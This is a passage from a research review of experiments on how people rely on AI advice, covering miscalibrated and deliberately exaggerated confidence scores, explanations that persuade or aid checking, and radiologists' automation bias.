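Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, kept a simulated AI's accuracy at 70% and varied only its confidence scores. With the AI's advice, participants classified photographs as showing New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and individual scores varied by up to 15 points around that average. After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then classified another 30, again without feedback.

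Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Someone choosing at random among the three descriptions would have been right a third of the time. Most participants in both groups thought the scores were about right.

| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from advice |
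|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Li and colleagues call overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". The rates are useful only for comparing the groups, because they can't all be shares of the same cases. Someone who adopted about a quarter of the correct advice and about a quarter of the wrong advice could not have adopted 57% of all the advice.

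An error of ten points in either direction thus lowered participants' accuracy by roughly five points. People working without the AI were right about 65% of the time, so the calibrated group's gain of 11.9 points probably took it to about 77%, well above the AI's own 70%. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' participants, people in this group seem to have had knowledge that made up for some of the AI's mistakes, and a higher confidence score could lead them to disregard that knowledge.

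### Telling people that the scores are wrong

People who don't notice miscalibration could be told about it. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people, who read before the practice round whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also received feedback on every practice photograph and a summary of the AI's accuracy at the end of the round.

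This time about three quarters of participants with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. Among those with the overconfident AI, misuse was lower than in the first experiment (32% compared with 41%) but disuse was higher (80% compared with 73%), and the two changes largely cancelled out. The gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not reliably different from the 7.2 points in the first experiment.

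Participants with the underconfident AI adopted its advice about as often as before. They should have adopted it more often, since they had been told, in effect, that the AI was better than it sounded. Their trust in the accuracy of its predictions was lower than in the first experiment, at 4.4 compared with 5.0. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to computers, so that overconfidence comes across as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. Participants may also have concluded that a system that states its confidence inaccurately is probably bad at other things too.

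The wording probably added to the problem. The message about overconfidence gave the example of an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The actual gap was 10 points, so anyone who applied the example literally would have discounted the advice too much. That doesn't explain the response to the underconfident AI, because overcorrecting its scores would have led people to rely on it too much. People did learn to correct biased scores in the dot experiment described earlier, but they had more feedback and the scores were far more informative.

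### Labels that point the right way

The largest reported benefit of good confidence scores comes from *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their minds. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone had solved about 26%.

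The researchers called an answer "calibrated" if it was right and marked high confidence, or wrong and marked low, and "miscalibrated" if the reverse was true. Eight puzzles had calibrated answers, seven had miscalibrated answers and five had answers marked medium.

| Measure | "Calibrated" answers | "Miscalibrated" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Overreliance ratio (automation bias) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
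| Underreliance ratio (conservatism bias) | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The overreliance ratio measures how many times as likely people who started with the right answer were to follow wrong advice as to keep their answer. The underreliance ratio covers people who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, and measures how many times as likely they were to end up wrong as right. A ratio of 1 means both outcomes were equally likely. When the AI gave correct advice with low confidence, the underreliance ratio was 6.29, so people who started with a wrong answer were about six times as likely to end up wrong as right.

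These large differences came from whether the confidence label matched the correctness of the answer. Fregosi and colleagues call this calibration, but a single answer can't be calibrated. If a system is right nine times out of ten when it reports high confidence, its calibration is fine, and the tenth answer is an error that the score allowed for. Fregosi and colleagues would count that answer as miscalibrated. Their figures for the individual labels confirm this. The overreliance ratio was 0.46 for all high-confidence answers and 0.14 for all low-confidence ones, the same two numbers as in the table, because they defined wrong advice as miscalibrated when it was marked "high".

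The experiment therefore compares labels that were always right with labels that were always reversed. It is good evidence that people follow labels without checking whether they are reversed, and that correct labels are valuable. It is much weaker evidence about a system whose scores are in a sensible order but ten points too high, which is the more common fault.

Even the 18-point difference is uncertain, because all participants saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. The calibrated answers may have belonged to puzzles on which advice was easier to use. One possible sign of this is that answers marked medium confidence had an overreliance ratio of only 0.07, lower than that of answers marked low, which the label alone is unlikely to have caused. The experiment also can't show whether labels were better than none, since nobody saw advice without a label.

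### The case for exaggerating

Li et al. and Fregosi et al. both conclude that developers should calibrate their systems' scores. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had already found a case where uncalibrated scores worked better. They reasoned that people don't use probabilities as a statistician would, so the most accurate number may not be the most useful to display.

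They first recorded how 246 people responded to advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was in fact the averaged answers of earlier participants, which made it fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict whether someone would move and how far, and used them to search for the display rule that would lead to the best final answers. The rule had the form

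displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α|A| + β)))

where A is the log-odds of the original confidence. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the score alone. Raising β lifts every score. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and nothing appears below 73%. The order of the scores stays the same, so their discrimination doesn't change.

The search produced a large β, and the researchers tested the resulting rule on new participants. In the United States, accuracy rose on nearly all of the tasks. In Britain, where they used only the painting and city tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with exaggerated scores than with honest ones. The difference was 8.5 points for the paintings and 1.7 for the cities.

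The adviser's higher accuracy explains much of this benefit. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people without advice were right 64% of the time. Participants weren't using all the good advice, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped, even a display that didn't indicate which answers were right. The benefit should shrink as the adviser's accuracy gets closer to the user's, and it did in Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, from 3.1 points with 85% accurate advice to 0.7 points with 75% accurate advice.

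Li and colleagues' results with an overconfident AI fit the same account. The AI was only about five points more accurate than the participants, who could apparently correct some of its mistakes, and pushing them to rely on it more did harm. Fregosi and colleagues also present their results as a warning against exaggerating confidence, but these are weaker evidence against it. Their logic puzzles tested confidence labels that were backwards, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues' rule never gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one unless the original scores did.

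### Adjusting for how people weigh probabilities

A milder proposal is to alter the score just enough to cancel a known human distortion. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, took the distortion from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In that theory a probability p counts in a decision as if it were

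w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an international survey's estimate for Americans, 90% counts as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. The display would have to show 90% for a forecast of 79% to carry its proper weight.

The researchers tested this on two tasks with 20 cases each. In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They read a borrower's details and rated how likely they were to approve the loan. They then saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Different groups saw raw scores, calibrated scores, or scores with the prospect-theory adjustment.

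Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's ratings tracked the model's predictions. Adding the adjustment to the calibrated scores made the ratings track the predictions more closely in both tasks. Stated trust didn't differ reliably between any of these versions.

Neither result shows much about whether people made good decisions. The raw scores were already fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, so calibration had little to correct. A rating that follows the prediction also isn't necessarily a good decision. If a loan officer always copied a badly inflated score, their ratings would correlate perfectly with it. Nizri and colleagues paid their loan officers according to whether borrowers repaid, so comparing those earnings would have been a better test of decision quality than the correlation.

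### Discrimination as well as accuracy

Calibration is only one of the properties that make a score useful. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that developers should also improve discrimination, which in some settings can matter as much as the AI's accuracy, or more. Their analysis starts from an ideal user who is right with probability h when working alone. Such a user should follow the AI whenever its score is high enough that its chance of being right exceeds h. If s is the score at which the two chances are equal, then

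final accuracy = h × (share of scores below s) + (share of cases where the AI is right and scores at least s)

A user who could perfectly tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones would follow the right ones and rely on herself for the rest. If the AI is right 66% of the time and she is right 55% of the time on her own (h = 0.55), her accuracy would be 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.55, or about 85%. If she couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, the best she could do would be to follow the AI every time and get 66%.

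To test this, Li and Steyvers asked 110 people which of four colours had the most dots in a three-second animation. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, had a chance to revise, and then learned the right answer. Each participant had one of five simulated AIs. The fourth column below gives an ideal user's final accuracy, calculated from Li and Steyvers's equations with h = 0.55, the participants' average before advice.

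| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its scores | Participants' final accuracy | Ideal user's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

Better discrimination added 11 points although the AI itself became no more accurate. The last AI was no better at the task than the participants were, yet it helped them more than an AI that was 11 points more accurate with an AUROC of 0.89. (Participants with the last AI slightly exceeded the ideal figure, perhaps because they started at 57% and could tell which of their own answers were shaky, which the calculation ignores.)

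This gives a bank choosing between two products a reason to ask both how often the software is right and how well its confidence scores separate good recommendations from bad ones. More accurate models usually have scores that separate the two better. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and this separation across 102 variants of open language models on a reading-comprehension test, but some models with low accuracy also had scores that separated right answers from wrong ones well.

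The formula assumes that the user is equally accurate whether or not the AI is confident, which Zhang and colleagues' results call into question. The assumption was reasonable for the animations, which all had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so none was designed to be harder than the rest. On income predictions, however, people did worse on the cases where the model was unsure. With good discrimination, the officer can see which recommendations to doubt, but her accuracy improves only if she can replace them with better ones.

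Calibration still matters even when confidence scores discriminate well between right and wrong advice. Participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn how reliable the advice was at each score. A loan officer who waits years to learn whether a loan was repaid has to take the score more or less at face value.

### Experts who hardly used the score

In all these experiments, participants had little to go on besides the AI's answer and its confidence score. When people have other evidence, they may ignore the score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents, built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions that teams answered together, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score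 and a short explanation, and chose a final answer.

The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, so they used the agents well. But confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched answers. A researcher with experience of quiz tournaments watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Teams cited agreement between the two agents in about 55% of these decisions, their own knowledge in about 35%, and confidence scores in about 2%. Just over half of the decisions based on confidence scores were right.

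That is roughly a dozen decisions, too few to say much about how well people do when they follow a score. The recordings also wouldn't show when a score influenced someone who didn't mention it. Still, the players had good reason not to rely on the scores. When the humans and the agents disagreed, picking the answer with the highest confidence was little better than chance. For example, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different developers had built the agents, and nobody had put their scores on a common scale.

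The result counts against the claim that people automatically obey a confident machine. It is less of a problem for calibration, since a sensible user would ignore these scores. Gor and colleagues recommend standardising confidence across systems. It wouldn't have been enough for each agent's scores to separate its own right answers from its wrong ones, because a player choosing between 93% from one source and 87% from another needs each number to match the actual chance that the answer is right.

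### Whether an adjusted score is honest

Exaggerated scores deceive the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede this and say that their method isn't suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues worry that a developer with a stake in the outcome could tune the displayed confidence to each user's level of trust and steer people into choices that hurt them. For example, if the bank's vendor earns more when officers accept more recommendations, it has a motive to conclude that exaggeration improves collaboration.

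Exaggerating the confidence score also makes it misleading for other uses. In the earlier example, where a repaid loan earned $2,000 and a default cost $20,000, lending was profitable only if the chance of repayment was above about 91%. If the true chance were 85%, the rule with α = 1 and β = 1 would display 94%. The officer would approve the loan, and the bank would lose an average of $1,300 on each one like it. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that designers could choose α and β to reflect the cost of mistakes, but they would have to know those costs in advance and choose new values whenever the bank changed its prices.

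The benefit may not last, either. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and didn't study how people adapt over time. Participants in the earlier dot experiment learned to discount inflated scores within 50 trials. An officer who learned of the exaggeration some other way might lose trust in recommendations that were just as accurate as before, as Li and colleagues' participants did.

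Nizri and colleagues' adjustment is easier to defend. If listeners treat 90% as 79%, a forecaster who means 79% gives them the right impression by saying 90%, and one could argue that this is the honest thing to do. But γ describes an average person choosing between gambles, and someone who reads the score literally would be misled by 11 points. Such people may be common, since participants in the dot experiment started out reading 90% as 89% on average. Nizri and colleagues suggest fitting γ to the task and the user, which would need a record of each officer's past decisions.

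Li and colleagues leave open whether regulators should require displayed confidence to match accuracy strictly or allow well-meant adjustments, and they call for an industry standard. Until there is one, the officer who sees "92% confident" can't tell whether the vendor has altered the number, or whether any change was for her benefit or the vendor's.

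## When explanations help users catch errors and when they persuade

Unlike a confidence score, an explanation gives the loan officer a claim she can compare with the bakery's file. If the software recommends refusing the loan because last year's tax return is missing, she can look for the return. But she may also assume that because the software gave a reason, it must have assessed the file properly, and refuse the loan without looking. Researchers have two main accounts of what explanations do, and each describes one of these responses.

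### A sign of competence or a cheaper way to check

On the first account, people take any explanation as a sign of competence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which people found even explanations with little content compelling. Readers who lack time or knowledge rely on superficial cues such as fluency, and language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

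Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer the second account. They argue that overreliance is a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, though not necessarily consciously, and when checking costs too much they accept the advice. The same people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would matter and they can spot one at a glance. A simple way to write this choice is that a person checks the advice if

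q × h × V > c

Here q is the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, h is the chance that checking would correct an error, V is what a correct answer is worth to her, and c is the effort of checking. If she takes an explanation as a sign of competence, it lowers q and gives her less reason to check. A good explanation can also give her more reason to check, by making checking easier (lower c) or more likely to correct an error (higher h).

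One explanation can do both at once, so the accounts don't exclude each other. But they lead to different predictions, especially about wrong advice:

| | Competence signal | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | Rises | Rises or stays the same |
| Error recovery | Falls | Rises if the explanation is easy to check |
| Explanation that is hard to follow | Still persuades | Has no effect |
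| Larger reward for being right | No clear prediction | Error recovery rises |

### Explanations that raise agreement with right and wrong advice

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone identified deceptive hotel reviews with 51% accuracy. They reached 75% with an AI's advice and explanations, but would have reached 87% if they had always followed the advice.

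Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Every AI-assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations for reviews highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by a person, while those for the LSAT were short written arguments. Each group had about 100 people.

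On all three tasks, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve their performance. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the score alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as the competence-signal account predicts. These effects offset each other in the overall results. The evidence for the drop comes from few items, however, since the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 beer reviews and seven of the 20 LSAT questions.

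Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes obvious and, because they learned the right answer after every review, became less willing to follow it.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. When 409 people described how they had worked, 138 mentioned using the explanations, 29 said the highlights helped them skim the text, and only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Also highlighting evidence for the opposing answer made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but it didn't make their final answers significantly more accurate. To answer correctly, people who doubted the AI's answer also had to know the right one.

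Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a chatbot. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, and responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right on half the questions. The experimenters also varied whether its responses included an explanation and whether they included links to sources. The last column below is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

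| Response included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta cited no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with its right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by about 5. People who saw only an answer agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the experimenters had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people who saw only its answer wanted to ask one, compared with 28% of those who saw an explanation.

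Longer explanations can also be more persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people read explanations that language models gave for their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The study used older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations further raised their confidence, even when the answers were no more accurate. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, adds that the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

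The effort of checking doesn't easily explain this result, because it might lead people to check long explanations less but wouldn't by itself make the answers seem more likely to be right. Most participants had little chance to check anyway, because they lacked the specialist knowledge that many of the questions required. Still, when Steyvers and colleagues matched the expressions of doubt in the explanations to the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

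### Explanations that readers can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether the effort of checking an AI's advice affects how much people rely on it. They used mazes because they could change the difficulty of the task and of the explanation separately. A simulated AI named one of each maze's four exits and, as its explanation, highlighted a path to it from the start. Its accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake without solving the maze.

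In small mazes, which people could solve easily, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's answer, and accuracy rose. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but didn't find a reliable one. They suggest these mazes weren't hard enough for the path to save much effort.

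Next, the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which participants had to follow through the maze square by square. In medium and large mazes, participants overrelied on the AI more with the directions than with the highlighted path, and about as much as those who saw no explanation. This counts against the claim that any explanation persuades, since the directions should then have increased overreliance above the level seen with no explanation. It doesn't rule out that a fluent explanation would persuade, because a list of directions lacks the fluency of a chatbot's answer and participants had already seen the AI make mistakes during practice.

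The researchers also made the mistakes obvious by turning the path blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. In another experiment, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a check always corrects the error, checking is worth an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

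To measure how much people valued explanations, a final experiment had participants choose repeatedly between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's answer and solving it for fewer credits with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the path than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations most where, according to the account, explanations save the most effort.

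Vasconcelos and colleagues use the account to reinterpret the earlier failures. On their reading, the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were too easy to need an explanation, and the LSAT arguments were about as hard to check as the questions were to answer. This could explain why the explanations didn't help, but not why accuracy fell when the AI was wrong, since an explanation that saves no effort shouldn't change accuracy. For accuracy to fall, the explanations must also have made the advice look more reliable.

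The maze path was also an unusually good explanation, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall must be right. Users can't verify a recommendation this way from a list of SHAP weights, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, because every weight can be accurate while the recommendation is wrong.

Some chatbot explanations contain errors that a reader can see. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect,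 but agreement was only slightly lower than with no explanation. The comparison is weak because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions.

Links to sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering agreement with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to open the links, so part of this difference may be because more careful people opened them. The experimenters assigned the links at random, so the overall benefit of sources is more certain.

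Opening a link took effort, as the second account predicts. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Some participants also wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but a chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented sources could gain the same credibility without giving readers a way to find its mistakes.

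### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, compares written explanations with probabilities on two different tasks. In the visual task, people worked out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a few written lines or a heatmap of the image areas that had most affected the AI's output. The students could change their answer at each stage.

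| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate without raising their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence but didn't improve their accuracy, so it seems to have acted as a small signal of competence. When the AI was wrong, the explanation didn't lead to more mistakes, and 33.7% of students' answers were right both before and after they saw it.

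The second experiment used the same kind of puzzle, and the third used LSAT questions. Each student saw one kind of support and answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right. Each group had 20 students. The table shows the results most relevant to explanations and probabilities.

| Task and support | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
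| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The accuracy formula from the start of the report reproduces the last column. For puzzles with probabilities, it gives 0.6 × 0.758 + 0.4 × 0.375 ≈ 0.605. The 57.0% for written explanations comes from the same calculation.

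On the puzzles, students given a written explanation corrected 13 of 80 pieces of wrong advice, while those given probabilities corrected 30 of 80. A test across all four groups with AI support fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also had different advisers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old language model, supplied the answers and explanations, while a specialised image network called DCNet supplied the answers and probabilities. Cohen and colleagues also selected the ten puzzles separately for each group. Because of these differences, one adviser's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

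Showing probabilities didn't lead to much better decisions either. Students who saw them corrected more errors but also rejected more good advice, and they scored almost exactly the 60% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. The probabilities contained more information than the students used. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the same students would have been right 69.5% of the time if they had taken the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than ten points apart and kept their own answer otherwise.

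On the LSAT questions, students who saw the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This comparison is cleaner in one respect, because ChatGPT-5 produced the answers, the probabilities and the explanations. Each group had only 20 students, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

The explanation group was 25.5 points more accurate than the probability group, mainly because the explanations persuaded students to accept correct answers. Higher agreement with correct advice accounts for 0.6 × (89.2 − 55.0) ≈ 20.5 of those points, and better error recovery accounts for 0.4 × (47.5 − 35.0) = 5. But if the explanations had only signaled that the AI was competent, error recovery would have fallen. Instead, it was the highest of the four groups.

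The improvement in error recovery is the less certain result, because the paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy on the LSAT questions, and one set is probably a copying mistake. Students with explanations did best but still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors (38 of 80), compared with 28 of 80 for those with probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A student can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. This can't fully account for the results, because the expert's explanations were also verbal and improved accuracy much less.

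The content of the two sets of explanations may account for the difference. The expert's explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones. ChatGPT-5 was instead prompted to comment on each option and how it related to the question. Students who compared those comments could have noticed that the case for the recommended option was weak. The experiment didn't vary this feature, so the suggestion is untested.

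The low accuracy with probabilities is also weak evidence about probabilities in general, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, so students had little reason to doubt it. DCNet's probabilities were more spread out across the options. Whether an explanation is more useful than a score therefore depends partly on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

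### Loans, job applicants and the user's own knowledge

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI support, and another saw only the AI's recommendation, confidence and overall accuracy. The rest also saw one of four explanations: three similar past applications, SHAP weights, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the application that would have reversed the recommendation.

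High confidence multiplied the odds that people would agree with the AI by about 3.4. The explanations had much less effect. The researchers had predicted that SHAP weights would produce the most accurate decisions, but the weights gave no significant advantage, as in Zhang and colleagues' small follow-up. Counterfactuals did slightly better but also missed the significance threshold, which the researchers had made strict because they were testing several hypotheses.

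In a further analysis, counterfactuals appeared to improve decisions when the AI was wrong and to make almost no difference to accuracy when it was right, which is what an explanation that helps people check advice should do. Yet participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP weights. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing their main results, so it is a better reason to run another experiment than to redesign the bank's software.

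*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), by the same researchers, combined part of the loan data with data from a task in which people screened job applicants. It compared explanations of the individual case, such as SHAP weights, with rules and summaries of the model's general behaviour. The AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of whether people decided correctly. With general explanations, the researchers' estimates correspond to 49% correct decisions when the AI's confidence was low and 73% when it was high. With explanations of the individual case, the figures were 59% and 81%.

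These percentages cover only cases where the AI was right, so agreeing was always correct. They are good evidence that people follow confident advice, and that they follow it more when they see reasons about the particular applicant. They don't show whether the confidence or the reasons help people catch mistakes.

The researchers analysed 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and unsure. They report that case-specific explanations reduced overreliance among people who enjoy effortful thinking less and increased it among those who enjoy it more. The result was barely significant (p = 0.041), and the paper's text gives overreliance rates between 11% and 28%, while its statistical model implies rates between 62% and 81%. The finding deserves little weight until someone resolves this discrepancy.

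To overrule the software, the loan officer needs knowledge that the explanation can't supply. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) used think-aloud sessions to study how people's intuition leads them to override an AI. According to Cau and Spano's summary of its income-prediction task, when the AI was right, people who saw examples of similar cases were more accurate than people who worked without an AI. When the AI was wrong, feature attributions tended to increase overreliance.

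Thinking aloud shows what people consider while they decide, but it can't isolate the effect of any one intuition. It may also make people more careful than usual, especially when little is at stake, so in real use even fewer people might compare an explanation with what they know.

Users who know more about a case can check an explanation more easily. A loan officer who knows that the bakery's owner has just changed banks can immediately discount a short credit history. A new employee would have to investigate first, and so has more reason to accept the explanation without checking it.

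### Which account fits which task

The evidence favours the view that explanations help by making advice easier to check, at least for tasks in which the reader can verify a step of the explanation without solving the whole problem. Mazes are the clearest case, and LSAT questions are a plausible one. Sources fit too, since they helped people reject wrong answers even though most people didn't open them. In all these tasks, explanations or sources helped people recover from more of the AI's errors without making them reject more good advice, which a signal of the AI's competence alone can't explain.

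The competence-signal account fits better when readers can't judge the content, as with trivia and specialist questions, or when the explanation only points to evidence for the answer, as with highlighted words in a review. Fluency and length can then influence people. The evidence from loan and hiring decisions is too weak to show which account fits better. Case-specific explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, which is consistent with both accounts, and the data on wrong advice are either exploratory or unreliable.

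The theory that explanations help users catch errors when the explanations are easy to check also has a weakness. Researchers often decide how hard an explanation was to check only after they know whether it worked, as with the medium-sized mazes. A stronger test would measure how long people take to verify each explanation and use those times to predict its effect on error recovery before running the experiment.

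## How expertise, self-confidence and incentives change reliance

People who know a subject well can check an explanation more easily, so experienced professionals should catch more of an AI's mistakes than beginners do. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists. Each graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. A program suggested a category for each mammogram and displayed a heatmap. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

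When the AI's suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced group had read mammograms for five months on average and the very experienced group for almost 11 years. Experience therefore helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group, which had only five people, got more than half of these cases wrong.

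The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it, which let them control exactly when the advice was wrong. The results therefore show how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to an AI, but provide little evidence about any real product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40.

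The AI's error rate strongly affects the radiologists' overall accuracy. With 12 errors in 40 cases, the accuracy formula gives 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8 ≈ 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced one. If the AI erred in only 5% of cases and the radiologists responded in the same way, the figures would be about 77% and 80%. But they might respond differently, because someone who rarely sees a mistake has less reason to look for one. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can follow wrong advice, but it can't show how many errors this would cause in a clinic.

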